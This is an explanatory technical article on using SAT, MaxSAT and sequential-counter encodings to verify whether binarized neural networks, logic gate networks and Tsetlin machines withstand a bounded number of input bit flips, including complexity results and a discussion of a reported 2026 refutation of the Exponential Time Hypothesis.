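# Checking with SAT solvers whether a Boolean-logic classifier withstands a bounded number of input bit flips

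## Classifiers over bits, Hamming distance and SAT solvers

A Boolean-logic classifier is a program that computes a class from a string of bits using logical or counting operations. Each step is a rule such as "output 1 if both of these bits are 1" or "output 1 if at least twenty of these bits are 1", so the whole program can be written as one large Boolean formula, which combines true/false variables with AND, OR and NOT. This lets us determine exactly whether someone could change the class by changing only a few input bits. The usual tool is a SAT solver, a program that finds values that make a Boolean formula true or proves that none exist.

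Black-and-white images are one source of such inputs. Balkanski, Chase and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* that software that reads cheques, number plates and invoices typically converts the scan to black and white before classifying it. In their tests on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, a grey pixel with brightness from 0 to 127 becomes a 0 and a brighter one becomes a 1. An MNIST image has 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 bits, and flipping a bit turns one pixel from black to white or back.

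*Verifying Properties of Tsetlin Machines* (Przybysz, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2023) encodes film reviews from IMDB as 5,000 bits each, one for each of the 5,000 most frequent words, with a 1 if the word occurs. This discards word order and repetition. Flipping a bit means adding a word to the review or deleting one. The classifier, a Tsetlin machine, consists of learned rules that vote. One rule in the paper's toy example votes "positive" when "truly" is present and "depressive", "long" and "worst" are all absent, so adding "worst" stops the rule from voting.

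The classifier researchers have checked most often with SAT solvers is the binarized neural network (BNN), a neural network whose activations (the values passed between layers), and usually weights, take only two values. A neuron in an ordinary network multiplies each input by a weight and adds the products. In the BNNs of *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020), the inputs to a neuron are 0 or 1 and the weights are +1 or −1, or 0 where training has removed a connection. The neuron therefore adds some bits, subtracts others, and outputs 1 if the result reaches a threshold. With weights +1, +1 and −1 and a threshold of 1, for example, it outputs 1 exactly when at least two of these hold: the first bit is 1, the second bit is 1, and the third bit is 0. The last layer computes a score for each class, and the network picks the class with the highest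 score. BNNs need little memory and run fast, which suits them to phones and embedded devices (*Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, 2017).

Logic gate networks do no counting until the end. Each unit is a gate that takes two input bits and computes one of the 16 possible functions of two bits, such as AND or XOR. The final layer has one block of bits per class, and the network predicts the class whose block has the most 1s. Mommen, Keuninckx and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks*, reached 98.92% accuracy on MNIST with two layers of 8,000 gates. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2024), in *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, reached 86.29% with 61 million gates, while conventional networks had passed 95% years earlier.

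### Distance in flips

The Hamming distance between two bit strings of equal length is the number of positions in which they differ: 10110 and 10011 are at distance 2. The Hamming ball of radius k around an input x contains every string that at most k flips can produce from x, including x itself. A classifier is k-robust at x if no input in that ball gets a different class from x. The robustness radius of x is the smallest number of flips that changes the class. Writing f for the classifier and d for the Hamming distance,

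r(x) = min { d(x, x′) : f(x′) ≠ f(x) },

and x is k-robust exactly when r(x) > k.

For example, suppose a classifier over five bits outputs 1 when at least three of them are 1. The input 11111 has radius 3, since two flips still leave three 1s. The input 11100 gets the same class but has radius 1. The radius does not depend on whether the class is correct. An image of a 7 that the classifier labels as a 1 may well be 5-robust, in which case flipping a few bits does not correct the error.

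Przybysz and colleagues define robustness as above, with ε in place of k. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) defines the radius in the same way but calls an input "k-robust" when its radius equals k, so a single flip can reclassify an image that the paper calls "1-robust".

Most work on adversarial examples (inputs that someone has altered slightly in order to cause a misclassification) limits the alteration differently. An L-infinity bound limits how far each input number may move and sets no limit on how many of them move. With a bound of 0.1 on pixels that range from 0 to 1, all 784 pixels may change at once, each by up to 0.1. With a limit of three flips, 781 pixels stay exactly as they were and three change completely. On raw bits an L-infinity bound is useless, because two bits differ by either 0 or 1: a bound below 1 permits no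 change at all, and a bound of 1 permits every possible input. (Applied to the grey image before conversion, the bound makes sense again, but then every pixel near the cut-off can flip at the same time.)

A classifier over bits can take in numbers through thermometer encoding, which writes a number as a row of bits in which the first v bits are 1 and the rest are 0. *DeepRobust* (2020), a paper on a software library for attacks and defences, gives the example of 0.66 at ten levels, which becomes 1111110000. Moving the number up by two levels gives 1111111100, at Hamming distance 2, so the count of differing bits measures how far the number has moved. However, flipping the third bit of 1111110000 gives 1101110000, which encodes no number, and a checker that permits this flip tests the classifier on inputs that cannot occur. Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are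 Good for Verification*, therefore require every row to be a proper thermometer, and then let each numerical feature differ by at most ε bits. Since any number of those features may change together, this is an L-infinity bound expressed in bits. Jia and Rinard also use thermometer encoding to express an L-infinity bound. Such a bound limits the change in each feature, not the total number of flips, so a percentage reported under one kind of bound does not apply to the other.

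### Trying every input

The most direct way to decide whether a classifier is k-robust at x is to run it on every input in the ball. For n input bits the ball holds

C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,k)

strings, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i positions out of n. The classifiers in question are fast: Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, report more than a million MNIST images per second on a single processor core. The table shows the size of the ball and how long a full pass takes at exactly a million inputs per second, assuming the same speed for the longer inputs.

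| Radius | 784 bits (MNIST image) | Time | 5,000 bits (film review) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 785 | under 1 millisecond | 5,001 | 5 milliseconds |
| 2 | about 308,000 | 0.3 seconds | 12.5 million | 13 seconds |
| 3 | about 80 million | 80 seconds | 20.8 billion | 6 hours |
| 4 | 15.7 billion | 4 hours | 26 trillion | 10 months |
| 5 | 2.45 trillion | 28 days | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ | 820 years |

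(Przybysz and colleagues put the number of combinations for five flips in a review at "more than 120 billion", which is true but too low by a factor of about 200,000.)

At radius 1, enumeration is clearly better than a SAT solver. It takes a few lines of code, requires trusting only the classifier itself, and also yields the exact number of class-changing flips. Przybysz and colleagues report average solver times of 0.92 to 13.85 seconds per digit image at radius 1, for a question that 784 trials would have answered. A correct solver result at one flip is therefore no evidence that the solver was needed. Enumerating radius 3 on one digit is still feasible on a laptop, though slow. More hardware extends the limit only a little. A thousand cores would bring radius 5 on one digit down to about 41 minutes, but radius 7 on the same digit would take them more than a year.

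### Searching for an attack

Another approach is to search the Hamming ball for a misclassified input without covering the whole ball. Balkanski and colleagues used a greedy search for this. Their simplest version tries flipping each pixel in turn, keeps the flip that most reduces the classifier's confidence in the correct class, and repeats. They ran it on ten MNIST digits from each class against a conventional network with 99% accuracy. For 80% of the images, flipping at most 7 of the 784 pixels changed the class. With Tesseract, a widely used program for reading printed text, flipping a single pixel caused about half of 100 four-letter words to be read as a different English word.

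A successful attack is conclusive, because anyone can run the classifier on the altered image and see the new class. It also puts an upper limit on the radius. An attack with 7 flips, for example, shows that the radius is 7 or less. A failed search doesn't show whether the classifier is robust or the search missed an attack. Suppose the class changes only when two particular pixels flip together, and neither flip alone affects the confidence. The radius is then at most 2, but a greedy search may miss the attack because flipping either pixel first brings no improvement. Robustness is also a real possibility, and Balkanski and colleagues prove that even some very simple classifiers have it. For ten classes and 784 pixels, their theorem guarantees that there is a linear classifier for which every class contains an image that withstands 165 flips.

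Standard attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input most increases the error. Logic gates and thresholds have no useful gradient, since a tiny change in an input either does nothing or flips an output. An attacker has to compute the direction from a smooth approximation, and the attack is only as good as that approximation. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that a defence can therefore appear much stronger than it is. One example was thermometer encoding, which *Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy and colleagues, 2018) had proposed as a defence, reporting 79.16% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attack then known. Athalye and colleagues replaced the steps that lack a gradient with smooth approximations and reduced accuracy to 0%. The two figures are not quite comparable,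 because the 0% is for the encoding alone and the original proposal combined it with training on attacked images. Still, the encoding by itself had mostly made the weakness harder for the attack to find.

Jia and Rinard could measure how much a gradient attack overstated robustness because they had an exact checker to compare it with. One of their BNNs for CIFAR-10 classified 22.79% of test images correctly under a gradient attack with an L-infinity bound of 8/255, but the exact check found that only 11.13% were robust within that bound. The attack had therefore missed adversarial examples for about half of the images that seemed robust. When they trained with a better approximation to the gradient, the gap shrank to 24.69% under attack against 20.08% by the exact check.

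### How a SAT solver covers the whole ball

SAT, short for satisfiability, is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a Boolean formula makes the formula true. Solvers usually expect the formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF): an AND of clauses, each of which is an OR of variables or negated variables. Here is a small one, with ∨ for OR, ∧ for AND and ¬ for NOT:

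(¬a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ c) ∧ (¬b ∨ ¬c) ∧ (a ∨ d) ∧ (d ∨ e)

A modern solver works by conflict-driven clause learning. It decides on a value for one variable, such as e = true, and then for another, such as a = true. After each decision it propagates, which means that wherever all but one entry of a clause is false, it sets the last entry to true. With a true, the first clause forces b to be true and the second forces c to be true. But the third clause forbids b and c from both being true, which is a conflict. The solver traces the conflict back to the decisions that caused it, in this case only a = true. It adds the new clause (¬a) to the formula and undoes decisions as needed. Now a must be false, the fourth clause forces d to be true, and setting b to false completes a satisfying assignment. A plain backtracking search, which only ever reverses its latest decision, can meet the same conflict repeatedly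 under different values of irrelevant variables such as e.

Adding a sixth clause, (a ∨ ¬d), would make the formula unsatisfiable. With a set to false, an existing clause would force d to be true and the new one would force it to be false, and the solver would have no decision left to undo.

Learned clauses let a solver cover a Hamming ball without visiting every point. For example, a formula might be true exactly when at most five flips change the class of a digit, with one variable for each possible flip. If the solver traces a conflict to two decisions, "pixel 12 flips" and "pixel 300 flips", it learns a clause that excludes every set of flips containing both, about 80 million sets in one step. But conflicts may each depend on many decisions. The learned clauses are then long and exclude little, and the search can become slower than enumeration. In practice the method has done remarkably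 well. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, a 2023 survey article, describes hardware-checking problems with tens of thousands of variables and clauses on which clause learning beat every other approach by up to two orders of magnitude. The article also says that nobody fully understands why clause learning works so well, and that solvers still do poorly on certain random and cryptographic formulas.

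For a robustness question, "satisfiable" means that some set of at most k flips changes the class. The solver's solution shows which bits to flip, and one can check it by flipping them in the input and running the classifier. "Unsatisfiable" means that no such set exists, so the input is k-robust. No single input can confirm this result, and for years users had to trust the solver. Many solvers can now write out a proof, commonly in the DRAT format, which a separate and much simpler program can check step by step. These proofs can be very large, and one in pure mathematics took up more than 200 terabytes.

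The solver may also run out of time, which leaves the input's robustness unknown. Przybysz and colleagues allowed 300 seconds per image. For the largest of their three digit classifiers, the solver settled 7 of 200 images at three flips, finding 5 robust and 2 not, and settled none at five flips. The three-flip results show only that between 5 and 198 of the 200 images are 3-robust. Reporting 71% robustness, based on the 7 settled images, would be wrong because images that a solver settles quickly may differ from those it cannot settle.

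## Writing the question as a formula, and how hard it is to answer

To check robustness with a SAT solver, one writes a formula whose solutions are the sets of at most k flips that change the class. One part of the formula defines the altered input, another computes the classifier's output on it, and the rest limits the number of flips and requires a new class. If some bit strings don't represent any real input, extra clauses can exclude them. Przybysz and colleagues build their formula for Tsetlin machines this way. Only the part that computes the classifier's output depends on the kind of classifier.

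### Flip bits

Each input bit xᵢ gets a new variable eᵢ, its flip bit, which is true when xᵢ flips. The altered bit x′ᵢ is the exclusive or (XOR) of the two, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ ⊕ eᵢ

The check concerns one particular input, so xᵢ is a known constant. If the original bit is 0, x′ᵢ is eᵢ, and if it is 1, x′ᵢ is ¬eᵢ. The formula therefore uses eᵢ or ¬eᵢ wherever the classifier reads bit i, and the equation needs no clauses of its own. The number of true flip bits is the Hamming distance between the original and altered inputs.

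### Gates as clauses

The classifier's logic also has to be written as clauses. Multiplying it out with the distributive law can produce a huge number of them. The classifier (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (x₃ ∧ x₄) becomes four clauses, (x₁ ∨ x₃), (x₁ ∨ x₄), (x₂ ∨ x₃) and (x₂ ∨ x₄), one for each way of picking one bit from each pair. With twenty pairs there would be 2²⁰ clauses, over a million.

Grigori Tseitin described a way around this in 1968. Every gate gets a variable for its output, and a few clauses tie that variable to the gate's inputs. For an AND gate with inputs a and b and output g, the clauses are

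(¬g ∨ a) ∧ (¬g ∨ b) ∧ (g ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b)

The first two clauses stop g from being true when an input is false, and the last stops g from being false when both inputs are true. An OR gate needs (g ∨ ¬a) ∧ (g ∨ ¬b) ∧ (¬g ∨ a ∨ b). For any other two-input gate, each of the four rows of the truth table gives one clause, so four clauses are enough for any of the 16 possible gates. For example, XOR outputs 0 when a and b are both 1, so the clause for that row is (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬g), which rules out g = 1.

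The twenty pairs now take twenty ANDs and nineteen ORs, with three clauses each, so 117 clauses replace the million. Mommen and colleagues classified MNIST with two layers of 8,000 gates, which need at most 64,000 clauses, not counting the final tally of votes. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Goyal and Dutta, 2026) notes that, in general, the number of extra variables and the number of clauses both grow in proportion to the number of gates.

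The new formula has more variables than the old one, so the two are not strictly equivalent. But once the inputs have values, the clauses allow only one value for each gate variable, so every input corresponds to exactly one solution. The gate variables also help the solver. If two gates can never be on together, the solver can record this in a clause with two literals, however many input bits the gates depend on.

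### At most k flips

A cardinality constraint, here "at most k of the flip bits are true", is awkward to write in CNF. The direct encoding uses one clause for every set of k + 1 positions, which rules out all of them flipping together. For at most five flips in an MNIST image, this encoding needs about 316 trillion clauses, more than a hundred times the number of images in the ball.

Carsten Sinz's sequential counter, from 2005, keeps a running total instead. Let t(i, j) be a variable that is true when at least j of the first i flip bits are true. Then

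t(1, 1) = e₁, and t(1, j) = false for j > 1

t(i, 1) = eᵢ ∨ t(i−1, 1)

t(i, j) = (eᵢ ∧ t(i−1, j−1)) ∨ t(i−1, j)

The last line covers the two ways to have at least j flips among the first i positions: either the first i − 1 positions already contain at least j flips, or they contain at least j − 1 and position i flips too. Each such line becomes four clauses of at most three literals. Adding the clause ¬t(n, k+1) limits the total over all n positions to at most k flips.

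For 784 bits and five flips, this comes to 4,704 variables and 18,017 clauses. Sinz's own version is smaller still, with (n−1)k variables and 2nk + n − 3k − 1 clauses, or 3,915 and 8,608 here. It omits the clauses that stop a running total from being too high, since an inflated total never helps a solution stay under the limit. Those clauses are necessary in a reified cardinality constraint, where other parts of the formula use the counter's result as a value. For example, the output of a BNN neuron must be true when enough of the inputs agree with their weights and false otherwise, because the next layer uses both values.

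Przybysz and colleagues print the formula with the negation in front of the whole counter instead of only its last bit. Read literally, this removes the limit, because a solver can make the negated part true by setting one running total incorrectly and then flip any number of bits. Their experiments almost certainly did not use that version. With no limit on flips, only a classifier that never changes its answer would count as robust, but they found 171 of 200 digit images robust to one flip with their smallest model.

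### A different class

With two classes, a single clause requires the classifier's output to differ from the original input's class. If that class is 1 and the variable o represents the output, the clause is (¬o).

With more than two classes, the prediction changes if any other class d beats the original class c. Most classifiers over bits decide this by counting votes. The sequential counter makes the counts easy to compare because its last row is the total in thermometer encoding. Class d has at least as many votes as class c exactly when every bit that is 1 in c's row is also 1 in d's. For d to have strictly more, some bit must also be 1 in d's row and 0 in c's. One can join the conditions for all the other classes with an OR or run the solver once for each class.

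The formula must break ties the same way the program does. If the program gives a tied vote to the class with the lower number, a lower-numbered rival only has to match the votes of the originally predicted class, while a higher-numbered rival has to exceed them. An encoding with a different rule can report an attack that doesn't work on the real program, or miss one that does.

### Excluding invalid inputs

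The formula so far lets any bit flip independently of the others, which is right for black-and-white pixels but not for bits that together encode one number or category. In a thermometer row, for example, a 1 may never follow a 0. Adding the clause (x′ᵢ ∨ ¬x′ᵢ₊₁) for each pair of neighbours in the row enforces this and rules out strings such as 1101110000.

A category is often encoded as a row of bits with exactly one 1, such as 0100 for the second of four options. One clause requires at least one 1, and a clause for each pair of positions prevents both from being 1. Changing the category then takes two flips, one to clear the old bit and one to set the new one. If all the features are encoded this way, every input is 1-robust for any classifier, and a limit of k flips allows at most k/2 features to change, rounded down. If an attacker cannot change bit i, the clause (¬eᵢ) keeps it fixed.

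Extra clauses can remove solutions but never add any, so the radius among valid inputs is at least as large as the radius among all bit strings. Using them wrongly can therefore make the classifier look more robust than it is. They belong in the formula only if the step that produces the bits cannot output an invalid string. For instance, they don't belong in a check against faults that flip bits in memory.

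### A four-bit example

Take f = (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (x₃ ∧ x₄) at the input 1111, which has class 1. All the original bits are 1, so each x′ᵢ is ¬eᵢ. Let a and b be the outputs of the two AND gates and o the output of the OR gate. Tseitin's method gives

(¬a ∨ ¬e₁) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬e₂) ∧ (a ∨ e₁ ∨ e₂)

(¬b ∨ ¬e₃) ∧ (¬b ∨ ¬e₄) ∧ (b ∨ e₃ ∨ e₄)

(o ∨ ¬a) ∧ (o ∨ ¬b) ∧ (¬o ∨ a ∨ b)

and the demand for a different class adds (¬o). With o false, propagation makes a and b false, which leaves (e₁ ∨ e₂) and (e₃ ∨ e₄). In other words, each pair needs a flip of its own.

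For k = 1 the limit is ¬t(4, 2). Running totals never go down, so t(3, 2) and t(2, 2) must be false as well. Suppose the solver decides that e₁ is true. Then t(1, 1), t(2, 1) and t(3, 1) become true. A flip at position 3 would make t(3, 2) true, so e₃ must be false, and (e₃ ∨ e₄) forces e₄ to be true. This second flip makes t(4, 2) true, which conflicts with the limit.

The solver traces the conflict back to t(2, 1), "at least one of the first two bits flips". It adds the clause (¬t(2, 1)), which forces both e₁ and e₂ to be false. That contradicts (e₁ ∨ e₂), and since no decision remains to undo, the formula is unsatisfiable. So 1111 is 1-robust. The solver never had to try e₂, because the learned clause about the running total ruled out flipping either bit.

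For k = 2 the counter gets another column and the limit becomes ¬t(4, 3). Flipping x₁ and x₃ is now a solution. It gives the input 0101, on which both AND gates output 0, and the running totals are:

| Position i | Flip bit eᵢ | t(i, 1) | t(i, 2) | t(i, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The radius is therefore 2. Of the six ways to flip two bits, four change the class, and the other two flip both bits of the same pair. If each pair were a two-bit thermometer row, the clauses (x′₁ ∨ ¬x′₂) and (x′₃ ∨ ¬x′₄) would allow only one of those four, which flips x₂ and x₄ to give 1010.

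### Finding the radius

A single call to the solver compares the radius with one value of k. Shi and colleagues point out that one can find the radius itself by trying k = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the formula becomes satisfiable, or by binary search, which needs about ten calls for 784 bits. Both methods work because a set of at most k flips is also a set of at most k + 1, so as k grows the answer changes from unsatisfiable to satisfiable at most once. If the formula is still unsatisfiable at k = n, the classifier gives every input the same class and the radius is infinite.

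Making fewer solver calls does not always save time, because some calls take much longer than others. With the smallest digit model of Przybysz and colleagues, the solver averaged 0.9 seconds at one flip, 26 at three and 71 at five, counting only the images it settled. Starting at k = 1 and going up puts the faster calls first, and still gives a lower bound on the radius if time runs out. An answer at one limit can also settle another. The three-flip test on that model found a class change for 117 of 200 images, so those images need no five-flip call.

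It also helps to build the counter only once, with enough columns for the largest limit. Checking a smaller limit k then only requires changing which of the variables t(n, 1), t(n, 2), … must be false. Many solvers accept this condition as a temporary assumption and keep their learned clauses for the next call.

A MaxSAT solver can instead do the whole minimisation. It satisfies every hard clause and as many soft clauses as possible. The hard clauses encode the classifier, the requirement that the class be different, and any validity conditions. The soft clauses are (¬e₁), (¬e₂), …, (¬eₙ), where (¬eᵢ) holds when bit i is not flipped. Each flip violates one soft clause, so the minimum number of violations is the radius, and the formula needs no separate limit on flips.

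On the four-bit example, one common kind of MaxSAT solver starts by assuming all four soft clauses. It finds that, given the hard clauses, (¬e₁) and (¬e₂) cannot both hold, and (¬e₃) and (¬e₄) cannot both hold. These two conflicts share no soft clause, so every solution violates at least two soft clauses. The solver then finds a solution that violates exactly two, such as flipping x₁ and x₃, so the radius is 2.

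### Why the problem is hard in general

NP is the set of problems whose "yes" answers have a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length). The problem of deciding whether some set of at most k flips changes the class is in NP, with the set of flips as the certificate. The opposite problem, deciding whether the radius exceeds k, is in coNP, where the "no" answers have such certificates. Shi and colleagues prove that this opposite problem is coNP-complete, meaning that every problem in coNP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method that solves it for all classifiers and all k would therefore show that P = NP.

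The proof starts from the known coNP-complete problem of deciding whether a formula φ over n variables, written as an OR of ANDs, is true for every assignment. The proof builds a classifier g = φ ∨ ℓ, where ℓ is one extra input bit. It then takes any input with ℓ = 1, so g outputs 1.

If φ is always true, then g is always 1 and the radius is infinite. If φ is false for some assignment, one can move to that assignment and set ℓ to 0, which makes g output 0. This takes at most n + 1 flips, since g has only n + 1 input bits. So φ is always true exactly when the radius exceeds n + 1, and anyone who can answer the robustness question can answer the question about φ. The extra bit is there because a φ that is always false would otherwise also have an infinite radius. (The paper sets the threshold at a radius of "at least n+1", which is one too low. If φ is x₁ ∨ … ∨ xₙ, then φ is not always true,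 yet g at the all-ones input has a radius of exactly n + 1.)

The proof uses a limit so large that every input lies in the ball. For any fixed k, the ball contains at most (n+1)ᵏ inputs, so the problem can be solved in polynomial time by running the classifier on each of them. Enumeration can still be impractical because k is the exponent. For five flips in an MNIST image, it takes 28 days.

The question can be hard to answer even for a simple classifier. One such classifier extends the four-bit example to an OR of many AND gates, each with two inputs and no negations, where a bit may feed several gates. To change the output at the all-ones input, the flips must include at least one input of every AND gate. If each bit is a point and each AND gate is a line between two points, the radius is the smallest number of points that touch all the lines. This is the vertex cover problem, which Richard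 Karp proved NP-complete in 1972.

It also shows how a search can avoid checking every point in the ball. The search picks an AND gate that still outputs 1. One of the gate's two inputs has to flip, so the search tries each in turn, and repeats until no such gate remains or k flips are used up. This creates at most 2ᵏ branches, or 32 for five flips, however many points the ball contains. A SAT solver isn't given this method explicitly, but on such a classifier its clauses have the form (eᵢ ∨ eⱼ), so setting eᵢ to false immediately forces eⱼ to be true. The number of points in a ball is therefore a poor predictor of how long a solver will take.

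Averages are harder still. Shi and colleagues consider the average radius over all 2ⁿ possible inputs and show that even the part of it that comes from inputs of class 1 is hard for PP, a class of problems that contains NP and whose typical question is whether most assignments satisfy a formula. Their proof takes a CNF formula φ and makes the classifier φ ∧ ℓ, again with an extra bit ℓ. Every input of class 1 has ℓ = 1, and flipping ℓ changes its class, so its radius is 1. Adding up the radii of these inputs therefore counts the solutions of φ. Finding a single solution, which is all that a SAT solver does, is not enough for that. (If one can first convert the classifier into a decision diagram, the radius of a single input takes only linear time in the size of the diagram, but the diagram may be huge.)

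### Binarized networks and covered images

The result for single inputs concerns Boolean formulas in general, and Goyal and Dutta show that BNNs are no easier. Their networks use +1 and −1 for true and false, and a neuron outputs +1 when its weighted sum plus a constant is at least 0. One neuron can represent a clause with three variables by computing the sign of x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 2. The sum is −1 when all three variables are −1, and at least 1 otherwise. A negated variable gets the weight −1. Another neuron computes the AND of m clauses by adding their outputs and subtracting m − 1, which gives 1 if all the outputs are +1 and at most −1 otherwise.

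Any CNF formula can be turned into a small BNN, and deciding whether some input makes the network output +1 is NP-complete. The bit-flip question is hard for the same reason. If the network outputs +1 on an arbitrary starting input, the formula is satisfiable. If it outputs −1, the formula is satisfiable exactly when flipping up to n bits can change the class, where n is the number of input bits.

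Goyal and Dutta also consider occlusion, in which a rectangle of a given size covers any part of an image. In free occlusion, each pixel inside the rectangle may take any value from 0 to 255. This problem is also NP-complete. In the proof, the rectangle covers the whole image, and an added first layer turns each pixel into +1 or −1 depending on whether its value reaches 127.5, so choosing pixel values amounts to choosing truth values for the variables in a formula.

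On black-and-white images, free occlusion is a restricted kind of bit flipping. A 2-by-2-pixel rectangle can change at most four bits, so a 4-robust image withstands every such rectangle. The converse does not hold, because four flips may also be scattered over the image.

If the whole rectangle has to be a single colour c, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. For a fixed position, the weighted sum in a first-layer neuron has the form mc + q, with m and q constant. As c increases, this sum changes sign at most once, at c = −q/m. A first layer with N neurons therefore has at most N breakpoints, which divide the range of colours into at most N + 1 intervals. Within an interval, no first-layer neuron changes its output. The later layers depend only on those outputs, so the class cannot change either.

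In the paper's small example, the rectangle covers four of an image's six pixels. Two first-layer neurons compute 2c + 2 and 2c + 3, with breakpoints at −1 and −1.5, so testing three colours covers the infinitely many possible ones. Testing only the darkest and lightest colours is not enough, because the class may change in a middle interval and then change back.

The algorithm as printed tests each breakpoint and one colour just below the lowest. This misses cases where a neuron's sum falls as c increases, because such a neuron still outputs +1 at its breakpoint and switches only above it. Also testing a colour inside every interval fixes this and roughly doubles the work. For a 5-by-5 rectangle on an MNIST image and a first layer of 500 neurons, there are 576 positions with at most 1,001 colours each, so the network runs at most about 577,000 times. At a million runs per second, that takes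 less than a second.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Przybysz and colleagues call exponential time in the worst case "unavoidable" because SAT is NP-hard, but NP-hardness alone does not imply this. It rules out polynomial time if P ≠ NP, but many growth rates lie between polynomial and exponential. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999, does imply exponential time. It states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT, the case where each clause has at most three entries, needs at least 2^(cn) steps on n variables. The hypothesis applies to robustness formulas because all the clauses for two-input gates and for the sequential counter have at most three entries.

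The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, and which also counts the solutions. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October 2026 with no human input. OpenAI's model independently found an algorithm of the same kind, and the proof checker Lean has confirmed both results. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the time bound for OpenAI's algorithm, for clauses of any fixed length, as 2 raised to a constant times n · log log n / √(log n), up to a polynomial factor. A simpler refutation followed a month later, as Cook reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

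So exponential worst-case time is no longer a safe assumption for robustness checking. The coNP-completeness proof is unaffected, because it translates one problem into another and doesn't depend on how fast either can be solved. The new algorithms also don't settle whether P = NP. Cook (2026) notes in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that no polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT is known.

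For a typical classifier, the new bound may not improve on trying every input. In that bound, n counts all the variables in the formula, including one for every gate. A network with 784 input bits and 16,000 gates has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible inputs, but its formula has more than 16,000 variables, and an exponent slightly below 16,000 is much larger than 784. The bound helps only if the number of gates and counter variables grows barely faster than the number of input bits. Fortnow makes the same point on the blog Computational Complexity about the travelling salesman problem, where translation into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the new algorithm brings no improvement.

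The refutation matters more directly for small k. A classifier can have one input bit for each person in a group and output 1 when at least k bits are 1 and all the people they stand for know one another. Starting from the all-zeros input, k flips can change the class exactly when the group contains k people who all know one another. Deciding whether it does is the clique problem. If ETH were true, no algorithm could solve this problem in substantially fewer than nᵏ steps, so for classifiers in general, checking every input within k flips would be close to the best possible method. That conclusion may still be correct, but with ETH refuted, this argument no longer supports it.

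None of this makes today's solvers faster. Even if the constant in OpenAI's bound were 1, the exponent would not fall to n/2 until n reached about 2²⁵⁶. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the actual algorithm's parameters that it amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every formula that fits in a computer's memory.

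Clause-learning solvers have an exponential worst case, and proving this requires no unproven hypothesis. When such a solver reports "unsatisfiable", its learned clauses form a proof by resolution, a rule that combines two clauses into a new one. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that some simple formulas have only exponentially long resolution proofs. His example states that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing. Counting shows at once that this is impossible, but plain clause learning cannot use that argument. Robustness formulas also involve a lot of counting, both in the limit on flips and in the classifier's thresholds and votes.

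## The first exact encodings of binarized neural networks, 2017 to 2018

In 2017, exact checks of neural networks worked only on small ones. Most networks compute with real numbers and use the activation function ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Each ReLU has two cases, so a checker that tries every combination must try 2³⁰⁰ for a network with 300 ReLUs. Earlier specialised tools could handle a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, to split a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary. This made it possible to prove properties of 45 prototype networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each had 300 ReLUs, which was about the largest size that could be checked.

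The values passed between a BNN's layers are bits, which makes it possible to encode a whole BNN for a SAT solver. Two groups independently worked out how to do this in 2017. Nina Narodytska and four colleagues posted *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* in September, and Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess presented their method in *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* in October.

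### A neuron as a count

A BNN neuron takes in bits and puts out a bit, but it computes with real numbers in between. In the networks of Narodytska and colleagues, bits have the values −1 and +1, and a neuron with N inputs works in three steps:

y = a₁x₁ + … + a_N x_N + b

z = α(y − μ)/σ + γ

output = +1 if z ≥ 0, and −1 otherwise

The weights aⱼ are −1 or +1, and the other constants are real numbers. The middle step, batch normalization, rescales the sum using two learned numbers, α and γ, and the sum's mean μ and standard deviation σ during training.

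A SAT solver has no real-valued variables, so it cannot represent y or z directly. In a 2018 overview, *Formal Analysis of Deep Binarized Neural Networks*, Narodytska wrote that the key insight was to treat the steps as one function instead of encoding each separately. After training, only the inputs vary. When α is positive, the condition z ≥ 0 rearranges to

a₁x₁ + … + a_N x_N ≥ t, where t = μ − b − σγ/α

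The left side is always an integer, so rounding t up to the next integer changes nothing. For example, Narodytska and colleagues use a neuron with two inputs, weights +1 and −1, and the constants b = −0.5, α = 0.12, μ = −0.1, σ = 2 and γ = 0.1. This gives t = −0.1 + 0.5 − 1.667 = −1.267. The sum x₁ − x₂ can only be −2, 0 or 2, so it is at least −1.267 exactly when it is at least −1.

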